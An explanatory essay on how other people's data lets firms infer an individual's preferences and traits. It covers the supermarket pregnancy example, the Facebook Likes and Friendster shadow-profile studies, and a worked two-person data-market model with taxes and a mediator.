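# Preference learning when other people's data reveals your own preferences

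## How other people's data can reveal what you want

Preference learning uses a person's choices, ratings, text or other behaviour to estimate what she wants. Shops use it to choose advertisements, and AI developers use it to train models whose answers people like. Most of the evidence for an estimate usually comes from other people, so shops and developers can estimate the preferences of someone who has declined to take part.

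In his doctoral thesis in law, *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) describes a hypothetical customer, Alice, who stays out of her supermarket's loyalty programme because she cares about her privacy. Thousands of other customers have joined and agreed to let the supermarket analyse their purchases. It finds that 90% of the women who buy certain products give birth within two months. When Alice buys those products, the supermarket can predict with reasonable accuracy that she is pregnant. Zuiderveen Borgesius based the example on a news report about the American chain Target. Pregnancy is not a preference, but knowing about it helps a shop predict what Alice will soon want to buy. Predicting an unstated fact about a person from other data is called attribute inference, and it is a step in much preference learning.

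The loyalty members' records are population data, which are records of many people from which a firm learns general patterns that it then applies to individuals. When Alice refused, she exercised individual consent, the permission that a person alone gives or refuses for the use of records about herself. Her refusal meant the supermarket had no loyalty record of hers, but she was still affected by an information externality (also called a "data externality"). This is the effect of one person's data sharing on what others can learn about someone else, which the sharer neither pays for nor gets paid for. The word "externality" comes from cases like pollution, where the buyer and seller of aluminium agree on a price that doesn't account for the dirty air their neighbours breathe. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, uses a related term for when a firm passes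 on one customer's data and so changes what another seller believes about similar customers.

An information externality can also be welcome. Google once estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, which could have helped even people who had never searched for anything. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, however, that researchers came to doubt the accuracy of the estimates.

Better consent forms would not have helped Alice. Even if every loyalty member had read all the terms and gladly agreed, the supermarket would have the same records and the same pattern. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a proposal for collective forms of consent, points out that a single person's refusal doesn't change the wider practice of data collection either.

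### Correlation and updating

Two facts are correlated when learning one of them changes the probability of the other. Sun gives an example with an online retailer and an insurer. Half of the retailer's customers value its premium product highly. Half of these customers also value the insurer's policy highly, compared with a quarter of the other customers. An insurer that knows nothing about a customer should therefore put the chance that she values the policy highly at 37.5%. If it learns that she values the premium product highly, the chance rises to 50%, and if it learns that she does not, the chance falls to 25%. Facts about different people can also be correlated. If friends tend to share tastes, learning that Bob likes hiking makes it more probable that his friend does.

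Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should move a probability, and it is easiest to use with odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times as common the evidence is among people who have the trait as among people who lack it. Suppose that one in fifty of the women who shop at Alice's supermarket will give birth within two months, which is odds of 1 to 49. To raise that probability to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the telltale purchases would have to be 441 times as common among those women as among the rest. If they were only twice as common, the probability would rise from 2% to about 4%.

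So a real correlation can still be nearly useless for predicting a rare trait in one person. This is a reason for caution about the belief that AI can infer any fact about a person from almost any data, which *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) calls "everything from everything" and disputes. More population data lets a firm measure a weak correlation more exactly, but the correlation stays weak. A firm can, however, combine clues. Nine independent clues that each double the odds would together multiply them by 512, enough to raise the estimate above 90%. In practice, clues often overlap (a woman who buys one baby product is likely to buy another), which makes the gain smaller.

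### Three routes to a prediction

In the law review article *Privacy Dependencies*, Barocas and Levy (2020) describe three ways one person's privacy depends on other people's disclosures: through her similarities to others, her social ties and her differences from others. Each corresponds to a way a system can learn what she wants.

The shop learns about Alice from data shared by people like her. It assumes that what is true of them is also true of her, even if they have never met her. Natalie Ram, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, explains that the similarity may be one that people recognise, such as age, race or gender, or one with no social meaning, as in behavioural advertising. For example, people who buy a particular lotion in a particular month don't think of themselves as a group. They are unlikely to know that the group exists, so it is hard for them to agree to withhold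 data.

The tie route uses data from people who know the person. Vertesi (2014), a sociologist of technology, describes her attempt to block it in *My Experiment Opting Out of Big Data Made Me Look Like a Criminal*. She tried to hide her pregnancy from marketing companies for nine months. She browsed baby sites through Tor, software that conceals where a user's traffic comes from, paid for her shopping in cash and turned down loyalty cards. She also asked friends and relatives to put nothing about the pregnancy online. Seven months in, an uncle congratulated her in a Facebook message. He thought he had kept his promise because he had not posted on her public page, but Facebook now had the information. Her story shows how a relative can reveal a secret, though she does not report that any marketer used it.

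Vertesi's uncle passed on a fact about her directly. A friend can also reveal something about her by sharing only facts about himself, if an observer assumes that friends are alike. Barocas and Levy classify this case, "the company you keep", under similarity. But it is closer to the uncle's message in terms of who could have prevented the prediction, because the records come from people she knows and could ask to be careful. Vertesi did ask, but her well-meaning uncle shared the fact anyway.

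On the remaining route, other people's disclosures make her stand out. If everyone else in a group has accounted for themselves, an observer can single her out by elimination. Her behaviour can also look odd against a background of normal records. Zuiderveen Borgesius mentions that Osama bin Laden's compound drew suspicion partly because so large a house had no internet connection. Vertesi describes a milder case, in which her husband went to buy enough gift cards to pay for a pushchair without a credit card and found a sign warning that the shop had to report excessive purchases of prepaid cards. Finally, when most people disclose and she does not, an observer can draw a conclusion from her silence, which Barocas and Levy call adverse inference.

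### What silence reveals

Suppose that a town has voted by secret ballot, and 60% of the voters hold a certain view. Later a website asks them all where they stand. Of those who hold the view, 30% say so. Of those who do not, 90% say so. Everybody who answers is honest. For every 100 voters, the result is this:

| | Disclose | Stay silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 who hold the view | 18 | 42 |
| 40 who do not | 36 | 4 |
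| All 100 | 54 | 46 |

Of the 46 silent people, 42 hold the view, so a silent person holds it with probability 42/46, or about 91%, compared with 60% for the town as a whole. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The starting odds are 60 to 40, and silence is seven times as common among holders (70% against 10%), so the odds become 10.5 to 1.

The inference requires holders and non-holders to disclose at different rates. If they spoke equally often, a silent person would still hold the view with probability 60%. Many people also have to answer the website, because silence is more informative when more people answer. If only 3% of holders and 9% of non-holders answered, non-holders would still be three times as likely to disclose, but the probability that a silent person holds the view would rise only to about 62%.

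An observer also needs a source for the 60% figure. In the public answers, 36 out of 54 people reject the view, which alone would suggest that two thirds of the town does. Only the ballot, which is population data that names nobody, lets the observer work out who is missing from those answers.

Four of the silent people do not hold the view, but anyone who does this sum will assume they do. If that bothers them, they will speak up, and then anyone still silent certainly holds the view. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) applies an economic argument about this kind of process to personal data. In the textbook version, sellers offer oranges in closed crates. The buyer knows that a crate holds at most 100 oranges and cannot open it before shipping, but can count the oranges on delivery, and the penalties for lying are stiff. A seller with 100 oranges says so, because a buyer would assume that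 a silent seller has fewer. The seller with 99 now has the most oranges of those still silent, so he speaks as well. The same reasoning applies all the way down to the seller with a single orange, so no seller can hide a low count by staying silent.

Peppet saw the beginnings of this in car insurance. Progressive offered up to 25% off to drivers who let a device record when, how fast and how they drove. Good drivers gain by accepting, so he expected insurers to eventually treat a refusal as an admission of bad driving. Another insurer, AnPac, gave a discount to families whose teenagers drove with a monitor. Only the parents saw the recordings, so AnPac relied on what it could infer from a family's willingness to install the monitor.

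His argument poses a problem for the usual remedy in privacy law, which is to give people more control over their data. If a person controls her records, an insurer or employer can ask her to share them, and her refusal then counts against her. The chief development officer of a company installing iris scanners across a Mexican city told a reporter, "When you get masses of people opting-in, opting out does not help."

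Most of Peppet's examples concern traits that people agree are good or bad, such as how safely someone drives, but one is about a preference. A student told him that another woman in her year was telling every potential employer that she did not want children in the next five years. The student felt she now had to say something similar, whether or not it was true, because employers would hold her silence against her.

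Full unravelling needs conditions that often don't hold. According to Peppet, disclosure must be cheap, the observer must be able to check it, and the observer must know that the silent party has something to disclose. He also cites a study of salad dressings from the years when nutrition labels were voluntary. Only low-fat dressings consistently carried labels, and shoppers could not tell the fattiest unlabelled dressings from the moderately fatty ones. Peppet thought that most of these limits would give people little protection as monitoring became cheaper, but he was forecasting from small programmes such as Progressive's, which had about ten thousand customers.

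The limits seem stronger for preferences than he allows for driving records. Nobody can verify a claim to prefer quiet holidays. Quiet holidays are also no better or worse than loud ones, so there is no top seller to begin the sequence. The weaker effect in the table can occur without verification or ranking, as long as many people answer the question and people on one side are more reluctant to answer it.

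### The input and the conclusion

A platform usually needs some small input about a person to predict her characteristics from other people's data, so that it can tell which pattern applies to her. If it knew nothing about her, it could offer only the average, which in the town above is 60%. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) write in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that a platform with data from one consumer can predict the characteristics of another without her participation, which is a little too strong if taken literally.

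The input may be as small as a name, a place or one message. A first name hints at age and sex, and a delivery address hints at income. People share these details for ordinary reasons and can hardly avoid it. Alice's input was her shopping, which she had to show a cashier in order to buy. On the tie route, a relative may supply the input, as Vertesi's uncle did. The silent voter's input is that she saw the question and didn't answer it.

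Agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to what someone infers from it. Alice accepted that the shop would see what she bought. She could not have worked out from her own basket what it would reveal, because that depends on patterns in other customers' records, which she has never seen. The shop may also find those patterns long after she shared her data. An address she gave for a delivery three years ago may support a prediction today that nobody could have made then.

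Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that rules about collection don't address the harm, since the people whose data the firm collected validly consented, and that regulators should act on the inference itself. Deleting Alice's data would not solve the problem either. If she asked the supermarket to erase everything it held about her, it would still have the pattern it learned from its loyalty members and could apply it to her next purchases. If the loyalty members withdrew their records instead, and the shop discarded what it had learned from them, it could learn from her basket only what she had bought.

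## Predicting people from their Likes and from their friends

Researchers have measured how well this kind of prediction works on real people. The best-known early study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), used Facebook Likes, which users clicked to show approval of things such as bands and brands. Its data came from 58,466 Americans who had installed an app named myPersonality and volunteered their Likes and profiles. Most also took a personality test, and smaller numbers answered questions about topics such as drinking and drug use. Likes were public by default at the time, so anyone who built a predictor from the volunteers' data could have used it on people who had never heard of the app.

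### From a table of Likes to a prediction

The researchers began with a table that had a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held a 1 if the user had liked that item and a 0 otherwise. The average user had 170 Likes, so more than 99% of the cells held a 0. Two people with similar tastes might have no Likes in common, which makes them hard to compare directly.

Singular value decomposition gets around this by replacing the thousands of columns with a few dimensions that reflect which Likes tend to occur together. In a small table, for example, three people might like pages about hiking and camping, and two others might like pages about opera and ballet. The method gives every page a weight on each dimension, and the squares of the weights on a dimension add up to 1. On the first dimension, hiking and camping each get a weight of 0.71 and the other two pages get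 0. A person's score is the sum of the weights of the pages she likes, so the three outdoor people score 1.41 and the other two score 0. The second dimension does the same for opera and ballet. Two scores per person now hold all the information in the four columns. In a real table the groups overlap, so most pages have some weight on every dimension, and the reduction loses some detail.

The next step is to relate the scores to people's answers to a question. Suppose all five people rated quiet holidays out of ten, and the outdoor people gave a rating of 8 and the others gave 4. The formula "rating = 4 + 2.83 × first score" fits these answers. A sixth person likes only the camping page and has never rated a holiday. Her first score is 0.71, so the formula predicts a rating of 6, based on her one Like and the other five people's data.

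Kosinski and colleagues did this on a larger scale. For most traits they kept the top 100 dimensions and fitted a formula such as age = α + β₁C₁ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀, where the Cs are a person's scores on those dimensions. They chose α and the βs to match the volunteers' real ages as closely as possible. For yes-or-no traits they used logistic regression, which turns a similar sum into a probability. They tested each formula on volunteers they had left out of the fitting. These volunteers stood in for people who never took the survey, although all of them had chosen to install the app.

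Volunteers who skipped a survey still helped to predict other people's answers to it, because their Likes were part of the data. Only 1,196 volunteers reported whether they drank alcohol, but the dimensions used to predict drinking came from every volunteer's Likes.

### What 88% means when a trait is rare

Kosinski and colleagues reported that their model correctly told gay men from straight men in 88% of cases. This figure is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher score than a randomly chosen straight man, not the share of men it classified correctly. Guessing would achieve an AUC of 50%. A firm using the model would have a long list of men, most of them straight, rather than pairs of one gay and one straight man, and would have to choose a score above which to label a man as gay.

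In the study, 4.3% of the men were gay. The table shows what an AUC of 88% would mean for 10,000 men with the same share of gay men, assuming that the scores of gay and straight men form bell curves of equal width.

| Cutoff | Gay men flagged | Straight men flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 344 of 430 | 1,914 of 9,570 | 15% |
| Strict | 149 of 430 | 191 of 9,570 | 44% |

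With the loose cutoff, a flagged man is about three and a half times as likely to be gay as the average man, but he is still probably straight. The strict cutoff makes a flag more reliable but misses about two thirds of the gay men. The share of correct answers would be no better as a measure, since a model that called every man straight would be right 95.7% of the time.

The AUC is closer to the percentage of people classified correctly when the groups are similar in size. The AUC for gender was 93%, which means about 85% of people would be classified correctly under the same bell-curve assumption. The model also did well at telling Democrats from Republicans (an AUC of 85%), but poorly at telling whether someone's parents had separated before she turned 21 (an AUC of 60%).

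Avoiding obviously revealing pages would not have protected people much. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The model relied on popular Likes that were each weak evidence, such as "Britney Spears".

For traits measured on a scale, the reported correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. *Toward Psychoinformatics* notes that two measures with a correlation of 0.40 share only 16% of their variance. The typical error of such a prediction is only about 8% smaller than that of guessing the average for everybody. Part of the problem is the personality test itself, since when people took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50.

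### Later estimates, and an attempt to hide

Later work broadly confirmed these figures. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for predicting five personality traits from social media. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43.

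Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) used a larger sample from the myPersonality project, 220,489 people, in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*. Their AUCs were 95% for gender, 89% for gay men and 78% for gay women, all slightly higher than in 2013. The result holds up with more users and a different analysis, but this isn't an independent replication, because the data came from the same app in the same period of Facebook's history.

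Goethals and colleagues also tested whether people could protect themselves by "cloaking" some of their Likes, which meant hiding them from the predictor. On average, a man whom the model labelled as gay had to hide only four Likes to lose the label, and a person labelled as Republican had to hide only six. But people went on liking similar things, and more than 80% of those labelled as Republican would later get the label again. Hiding whole categories of related pages protected people for longer, but it also reduced the accuracy of predictions they might welcome.

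### People who had not joined

Kosinski and colleagues hoped that transparency and control over data would let people balance the benefits and risks of prediction for themselves. Garcia quotes this hope in his lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, and asks whether anyone can guarantee such control. His own studies tested whether a social network could predict facts about people who had not joined it.

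The question arose partly from a Facebook bug that, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, exposed the email addresses and phone numbers of about 6 million users to their friends in 2013. Some users then noticed that Facebook had phone numbers they had never given it, which it had collected from their friends' contact lists. Such hidden files are called "shadow profiles". According to Garcia, the campaign group Europe-vs-Facebook had filed a complaint about them in 2011.

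Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, studied Friendster, a social network that was popular before Facebook. They used public pages saved by the Internet Archive, which covered 3.4 million profiles, mostly American, and 11 million friendships. They tested two kinds of shadow profile.

A partial shadow profile covers a member who has kept a trait private. The researchers took about a million users who had stated which genders they wanted to date, hid the answers of a random portion, and tried to recover them from the profiles of friends, friends of friends and one step beyond. They scored the results with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Predictions about users whose orientation was hidden improved as more of the others disclosed theirs. If disclosure rose from 10% to 90% of users, kappa would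 rise by about 0.19 for gay men but by less than 0.02 for straight men. When the model labeled users as gay women, it was right up to 60% of the time, but it identified only 2% to 4% of all gay women.

A full shadow profile covers someone with no account. Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so Sarigol and colleagues could treat the earliest users as the network's members and later ones as outsiders. They assumed that between 50% and 90% of members shared their contact lists, and then used the outsiders' friends to predict the outsiders' sexual orientation. The predictions improved as the network grew, except those for gay women. In one setting, the model correctly classified 52% of the outsiders who had at least one friend in the network. This is a modest result, because 47% of people in the sample for partial profiles were straight men, so labelling everyone a straight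 man would have done almost as well.

Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, extended the Friendster work to relationship status and found that network size and contact sharing multiply each other's effect. This may be because the network can link an outsider only to friends who have both joined and shared their contact lists. If half of her friends have joined and half of those share their lists, the network can link her to a quarter of her friends. If both proportions rise to 80%, it can link her to 64%. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, had already shown that members' contacts can also help predict which outsiders know each other.

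The predictions were much better for location. In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) guessed where people lived before they joined Twitter by choosing the most common city among their friends who had already joined and who used Twitter's phone app, which the researchers took as a sign of sharing contacts. The guesses named the right city 32% of the time and had a median error of 69 km, compared with 6,309 km when they used random Twitter users instead of friends. Backstrom had earlier used Facebook friends' locations to place almost 70% of American users with at least 16 friends within 25 miles of home, according to *Choosing the right home location definition method for the given dataset* (2015).

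All the "outsiders" in these audits later became members, because the researchers needed the true answers to check their predictions. People who never join may have fewer friends on the network or different kinds of friends. The friendships also came from records made after the outsiders had joined, so they could include people they met later. But the Friendster researchers had only public profiles, and the company had more data. The studies show that a network could have built profiles of outsiders but, as Garcia told Science News, not that any network did.

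### How much friends' posts reveal

In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) studied 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most often. They estimated that after someone leaves a platform, her friends' posts alone could give it 95% of the predictive accuracy it would have if it also had her own posts.

They measured how predictable a person's next word is. At each point in her posts, they found the shortest run of words starting there that had not appeared earlier. The longer these runs are, the more she repeats herself and the more predictable her writing is. They used the lengths to estimate her entropy, the average uncertainty in bits about her next word. To see how much her friends revealed, they looked for the same runs in her friends' earlier posts.

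They then converted entropy into a limit on accuracy, using a result known as Fano's inequality. If h is the entropy, n the size of her vocabulary and Π the highest possible share of correct guesses, then:

h = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(n − 1)

H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether a guess will be right, which is never more than one bit. The other term covers wrong guesses, when the answer could be any of the remaining words. A typical user had an entropy of about 6.6 bits and a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, which gives a limit of about 54%.

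The limit with eight or nine friends' posts was as high as the limit with the user's own posts. Bagrow and colleagues extended the curve beyond 15 friends and estimated that it would level off at 61% for friends alone and 64% for friends and the user together. The 95% comes from dividing 61 by 64.

Much of that figure doesn't depend on friendship. When the researchers replaced each user's friends with strangers, the limit still reached 51%, because everyone who writes in English repeats common phrases. By the same calculation, strangers would supply 80% of the achievable accuracy, compared with 95% for friends. The researchers used the strangers to show that friends carry extra information, and they do, but it raises the limit by about ten percentage points.

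The 95% is also a ratio of theoretical limits. Bagrow and colleagues did not predict anyone's posts, and real predictors can fall well short of such limits. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on artificial sequences in which neural networks made far more errors than the theoretical minimum.

In *Limits to Predicting Online Speech Using Large Language Models* (2024, last revised January 2026), Remeli, Hardt and Williamson tested the idea with language models. They collected 6.25 million posts from more than 5,000 users of X (formerly Twitter) and those users' peers. Individual posts were surprisingly hard to predict, and users' own histories helped significantly more than their peers' posts did. The result held when the researchers trained the models further on the extra posts instead of putting them in the prompt. Language models can already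 predict common English phrases, which may be why friends' posts added less here than Bagrow's figures would suggest.

This makes leaving a platform more useful than the 95% figure implies, since the platform loses its best source of information about the person. Bagrow and colleagues noted that information from friends can go out of date, and that friends may behave differently once that person has left. They also found less long-term information in friends' posts than in the user's own.

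Their method has since produced a similar figure for people's movements. Chen, Kelty and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, used check-ins from three services on which people recorded the places they visited. Friends' check-ins could provide up to 94% of the predictability available from a person's own check-ins. Check-ins from strangers who had visited the same places at about the same times could provide up to 85%, and on one service three such strangers were more informative than the person's closest match among her friends. A person can't ask these strangers, as she could her friends, to stop sharing their locations.

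Both studies needed the person's own data to find the other people. Bagrow and colleagues identified her friends from the accounts she mentioned, and Chen and colleagues found the relevant strangers from her check-ins. A platform with no data about her would first have to learn who her friends were or where she had been. A friend's contact list could identify her friends, which is why contact lists matter so much in research on shadow profiles.

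### Are these predictions only about groups?

The Friendster data partly support the objection that friends resemble each other too loosely for their data to reveal much about a particular person. In a sample of the network, about 30% of friendships joined two people in the same category of gender and stated interest, compared with the 21% or so expected if people had made friends at random, given the size of each category. A difference of this size can improve predictions across a million people and still leave most individual predictions uncertain.

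However, some people are much easier to predict than the average suggests. Sarigol and colleagues correctly labelled only 9% of gay male outsiders when about a tenth of their friends inside the network were gay men, but their success rate was clearly higher when the proportion was between 20% and 50%. A firm can also use only the predictions in which it has most confidence, as with the few gay women whom the Friendster model could identify. A predictor can also learn from patterns other than resemblance between friends. For example, gay men on Friendster were more likely than others to have both gay men and women as friends.

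Some traits are also easier to predict than others. People tend to live near their friends, so a few friends' cities can indicate where someone lives even if she has never posted. Friends are less alike in personality and opinions. For a preference such as quiet holidays, friends' data would probably shift the estimate without settling it, and the person's own choices would be much more informative.

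Weak predictions can still do harm. Kosinski and colleagues warned that a prediction of someone's sexual orientation could threaten that person's freedom or even life, whether or not it was correct. The straight men flagged by the loose cutoff in the table above would face the same danger as the gay men, and since they had no secret to keep, secrecy could not have protected them.

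## A data market with two people

The volunteers in the Facebook studies gave their data away. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a market in which platforms buy data, and shows that people may sell theirs cheaply even if they value their privacy. Each person's record also reveals something about the others, which lowers the price the others will accept for their own. As a result, people can end up worse off than with no market at all, even though they understand exactly what they are selling and are free to refuse.

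### How the model works

Each person has a type, a number that the platform wants to know, such as how strongly she prefers quiet holidays to loud ones. Types follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ², and different people's types can be correlated. Each person also owns a record, such as her purchases or searches. The record equals her type plus random noise with variance 1, so the platform can only estimate her type from it.

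The model uses squared error to measure how accurate an estimate is. A platform with no records would guess 0 for everybody, so its expected squared error for a person would be her variance, σ². Leaked information about her is the amount by which this expected error falls once the platform has records, whether hers or other people's.

The platform gains 1 for each unit of leaked information about anyone. Each person loses v for each unit leaked about her, where v is the value she puts on privacy. If v is below 1, the platform gains more from the leak than she loses, so a sale could benefit both of them. If v is above 1, she loses more than the platform gains.

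The platform offers each person a price for her record, and everyone decides at the same time whether to sell. Someone who sells gets the price and bears the loss from everything that leaks about her. Someone who refuses gets no money but still bears the loss from whatever other people's records leak about her. The decisions are in equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only her own decision.

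### Ana and Ben

Suppose the market has two people, Ana and Ben. Each has a variance of 1 and a v of 2, and the correlation between their types is 0.9.

If Ben sells and Ana refuses, the platform's best estimate of Ana's type is 0.45 times Ben's record. The information this leaks about her is the squared covariance between her type and his record, divided by the variance of his record (1 for his type plus 1 for the noise):

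0.9² / (1 + 1) = 0.405

The platform's expected squared error about Ana falls from 1 to 0.595. She therefore loses 2 × 0.405 = 0.81 and gets nothing in return.

Now suppose that Ana sells as well. If the error before the platform sees her record is R, her record removes R² / (R + 1) of it. With R = 0.595, that is:

0.595² / 1.595 = 0.222

Selling therefore causes Ana a further privacy loss of 2 × 0.222 = 0.444. The platform must offer her at least this much and has no reason to offer more. If she accepts, the total leak about her is 0.405 + 0.222 = 0.627, so she ends with 0.444 − 2 × 0.627 = −0.81, the same as if she had refused. The same is true for Ben.

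The table shows how Ana fares when the platform offers 0.444 for each record.

| Ana's choice | Ben's choice | Leak about Ana | Ana's payment | Ana's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells | Sells | 0.627 | 0.444 | −0.81 |
| Refuses | Sells | 0.405 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Sells | Refuses | 0.5 | 0.444 | −0.556 |
| Refuses | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both sell, the platform gains 1.254 from what it learns and pays 0.888, for a profit of 0.366. Ana and Ben lose 1.62 between them. The market makes the three of them worse off by 1.254 in total.

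### Why the price is low

If Ben kept his record, Ana's would leak 0.5 about her and she would want at least 1 for it. Ben's sale cuts her price by more than half, partly because the platform has less left to learn about her, and partly because the noise in her record stays the same size and so obscures more of what is left. As a result, the platform pays less for both records (0.888) than it would for one alone (1).

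For any number of people, the price that person i accepts is:

pᵢ = vᵢ × (σᵢ² − Lᵢ)² / (σᵢ² + 1 − Lᵢ)

Lᵢ is the information that other people's records leak about her. It equals dᵀ(I + D)⁻¹d, where d lists the covariances between her type and the sellers' types, D is the covariance matrix of the sellers' types, and I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the noise in their records. The price falls as Lᵢ rises.

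If ten people had sold their data, each with a correlation of 0.9 with Ana and with one another, her price would be only 0.065. It would never fall below 0.018, however many such people sold, because a tenth of the variance in her type is unrelated to theirs.

A correlation of 0.9 is much stronger than most of the resemblances between friends in the previous section. With a correlation of 0.3, Ben's sale would lower Ana's price only from 1 to 0.93. Darapaneni and colleagues write that a person's data is cheap because most of what it reveals is "already inferable" from what others have disclosed. In the model, this is true only when correlations are strong or when weaker clues from many people add up. Even in the main example, Ana's own record supplies about a third of what the platform ends up learning about her.

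The model also shows why it is risky to use the price of people's data to judge how much they value privacy. Suppose an economist sees Ana sell for 0.444 and assumes that her record is the platform's only source of information about her. Her record alone would leak 0.5, so the economist would estimate her v as 0.444 / 0.5 = 0.89. A v below 1 suggests that the sale did more good than harm, but her actual v is 2.

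### Could they both refuse?

Both refusing is also an equilibrium at a price of 0.444. If Ana expects Ben to refuse, selling would give her a payoff of −0.556, so she refuses too, and Ben reasons the same way. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when there are several equilibria, the platform gets the one it prefers.

The result in the example depends on this assumption. To guarantee getting both records, the platform would have to offer one person slightly more than 1, enough to make her sell whatever the other does, and then offer the other slightly more than 0.444. That would cost 1.444, which is more than the 1.254 the records are worth to it. Two friends who trusted each other to refuse could therefore stop the platform from buying their data. But if v were 1.5 for each of them, the same tactic would cost the platform only 1.083, and it would profit even if they expected each other to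 refuse. Trust is also much harder to establish among millions of strangers.

An agreement to refuse doesn't help when some people are willing to sell. Suppose Ben's v is 0.5 and Ana's is 3. The platform buys Ben's record for 0.25 but doesn't buy Ana's, because she would want too much. Ana loses 3 × 0.405 = 1.215, Ben breaks even and the platform gains 0.655, so the total is −0.56. Ana could in principle pay Ben to keep his record private, since that is worth 1.215 to her and his record is worth only 0.905 to the platform. But in the supermarket example, Alice would have had to pay thousands of loyalty members she had never met.

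### When the market does harm

Acemoglu and colleagues call an outcome efficient if it maximizes the total of everyone's gains and losses, including the platform's. They prove that the market is efficient when nobody with a v above 1 is correlated with anyone else. Some people may still get low prices for their data, but only if selling it does more good than harm overall.

The market is inefficient if the data of someone with a v above 1 is correlated with the data of someone whose v is 1 or less, provided the first person's v is high enough. People with a v of 1 or less always sell in the model, so she can't avoid the leak. Correlation among people who all have a v above 1 also makes the market inefficient, unless their v's are so high that the platform doesn't buy. In the example where Ana and Ben have the same v, the platform buys both records at a net loss to the three of them whenever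 v is between 1 and 2.82. With a correlation of 0.3, that range shrinks to between 1 and 1.10.

An inefficient market may still be better than none, since some of its sales do good. To show when closing it would help, Acemoglu and colleagues use two communities of ten people. In the first community, everyone's v is 0.9, and in the second it is higher. Everyone's variance is 1, and the correlation between any two members of the same community is 0.05.

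Suppose the correlation between members of different communities is 0.1 and only the first community sells. Its ten records leak roughly 0.50 units of information about each seller. The platform's gain exceeds the seller's loss by 0.1 per unit, so the ten sales add about 0.50 to the total. The records also leak roughly 0.041 units about each member of the second community. After counting the platform's gain, this subtracts about 0.41 × (v − 1) from the total, where v is the second community's value of privacy. The harm outweighs the benefit once v exceeds about 2.2. If the correlation between the communities is 0.05, this threshold rises to about 5.9.

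These thresholds are low partly because the sellers value their privacy at 0.9, which makes their sales barely worthwhile. If they valued it at 0.1, closing the market would help only if the second community's v were above about 12 (with a correlation of 0.1 between communities). In the model, weak correlations can add up to a serious harm, but whether a real market does more harm than good depends on values that nobody can infer from its prices.

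### Why competition may not help

In slides for a talk on the model, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2021) describe one case in which competition between two platforms helps and one in which it does harm. In both, two people choose different platforms because each wants to avoid the leaks from the other's record.

Competition helps if Ben's v is 0.5 and Ana's is 3. Ben sells to his platform, Ana joins the other and keeps her record, and the total rises from −0.56 to 0.25. Competition does harm if both have a v of 0.5. Both sell with or without competition, but with it neither platform can use one person's record to improve its estimate of the other person, so the total falls from 0.63 to 0.5. The platforms lose more from this separation than the two people gain.

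Splitting users between platforms can also make the service worse, since people often want to be on the same social network as their friends. If the benefit of being on the same network is large enough, everyone joins one platform, and the threat of them all leaving for its rival can sustain an efficient outcome.

The case in which competition helps depends on each platform making predictions only about its own members, so that Ben's platform doesn't use his record to make predictions about Ana once she joins the other one. The Friendster and Twitter studies give reason to doubt this. Platforms can also sell data to one another or to a broker, which would bring the leak back.

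### Taxes and a mediator

A tax on each sale could stop the harmful ones. In the main example, the platform makes a total profit of 0.366 on two records, so a tax of 0.19 on each would make it stop buying. But the ideal tax would be zero for people whose sales do good overall and high enough to prevent a sale for everyone else. To set it, the authorities would need to know how much each person values privacy and how much her record reveals about everyone else.

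A single tax rate for everybody is simpler, but it can also stop useful sales. For example, someone with a v of 0.9 whose type is unrelated to anyone else's would accept 0.45 for her record, which is worth 0.5 to the platform. The sale would harm nobody, but a tax of 0.19 would prevent it.

Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a mediator, a trusted third party that collects everybody's records, including those of people who don't want to sell. It alters the sellers' records so that they reveal nothing about the people who refused. If S is the list of records and Σ is the table of variances and covariances among everyone's types, the mediator calculates Σ⁻¹S and passes on only the sellers' entries.

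For Ana and Ben, this means subtracting 0.9 times Ana's record from Ben's, apart from a change of scale that doesn't affect what the platform can learn. The covariance between Ben's altered record and Ana's type is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so his record now reveals nothing about her. Ana can guarantee herself a result of 0 by refusing. If both have a v of 2, the platform would have to pay 2 for each unit of information worth 1 to it, so it buys nothing. Everyone ends at 0, so the loss of 1.254 disappears.

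But this protection can also reduce the leaked information about sellers, which Acemoglu and colleagues say the mediator leaves unchanged. Their claim is true if Ana and Ben both sell, because the platform can combine their altered records to recover the originals. If only Ben sells, his altered record leaks (1 − 0.9²)² / 2 = 0.018 about him, compared with 0.5 for his original record. The drop is this large because most of what the platform could learn about Ben from his original record also applied to Ana, so the mediator has to remove it.

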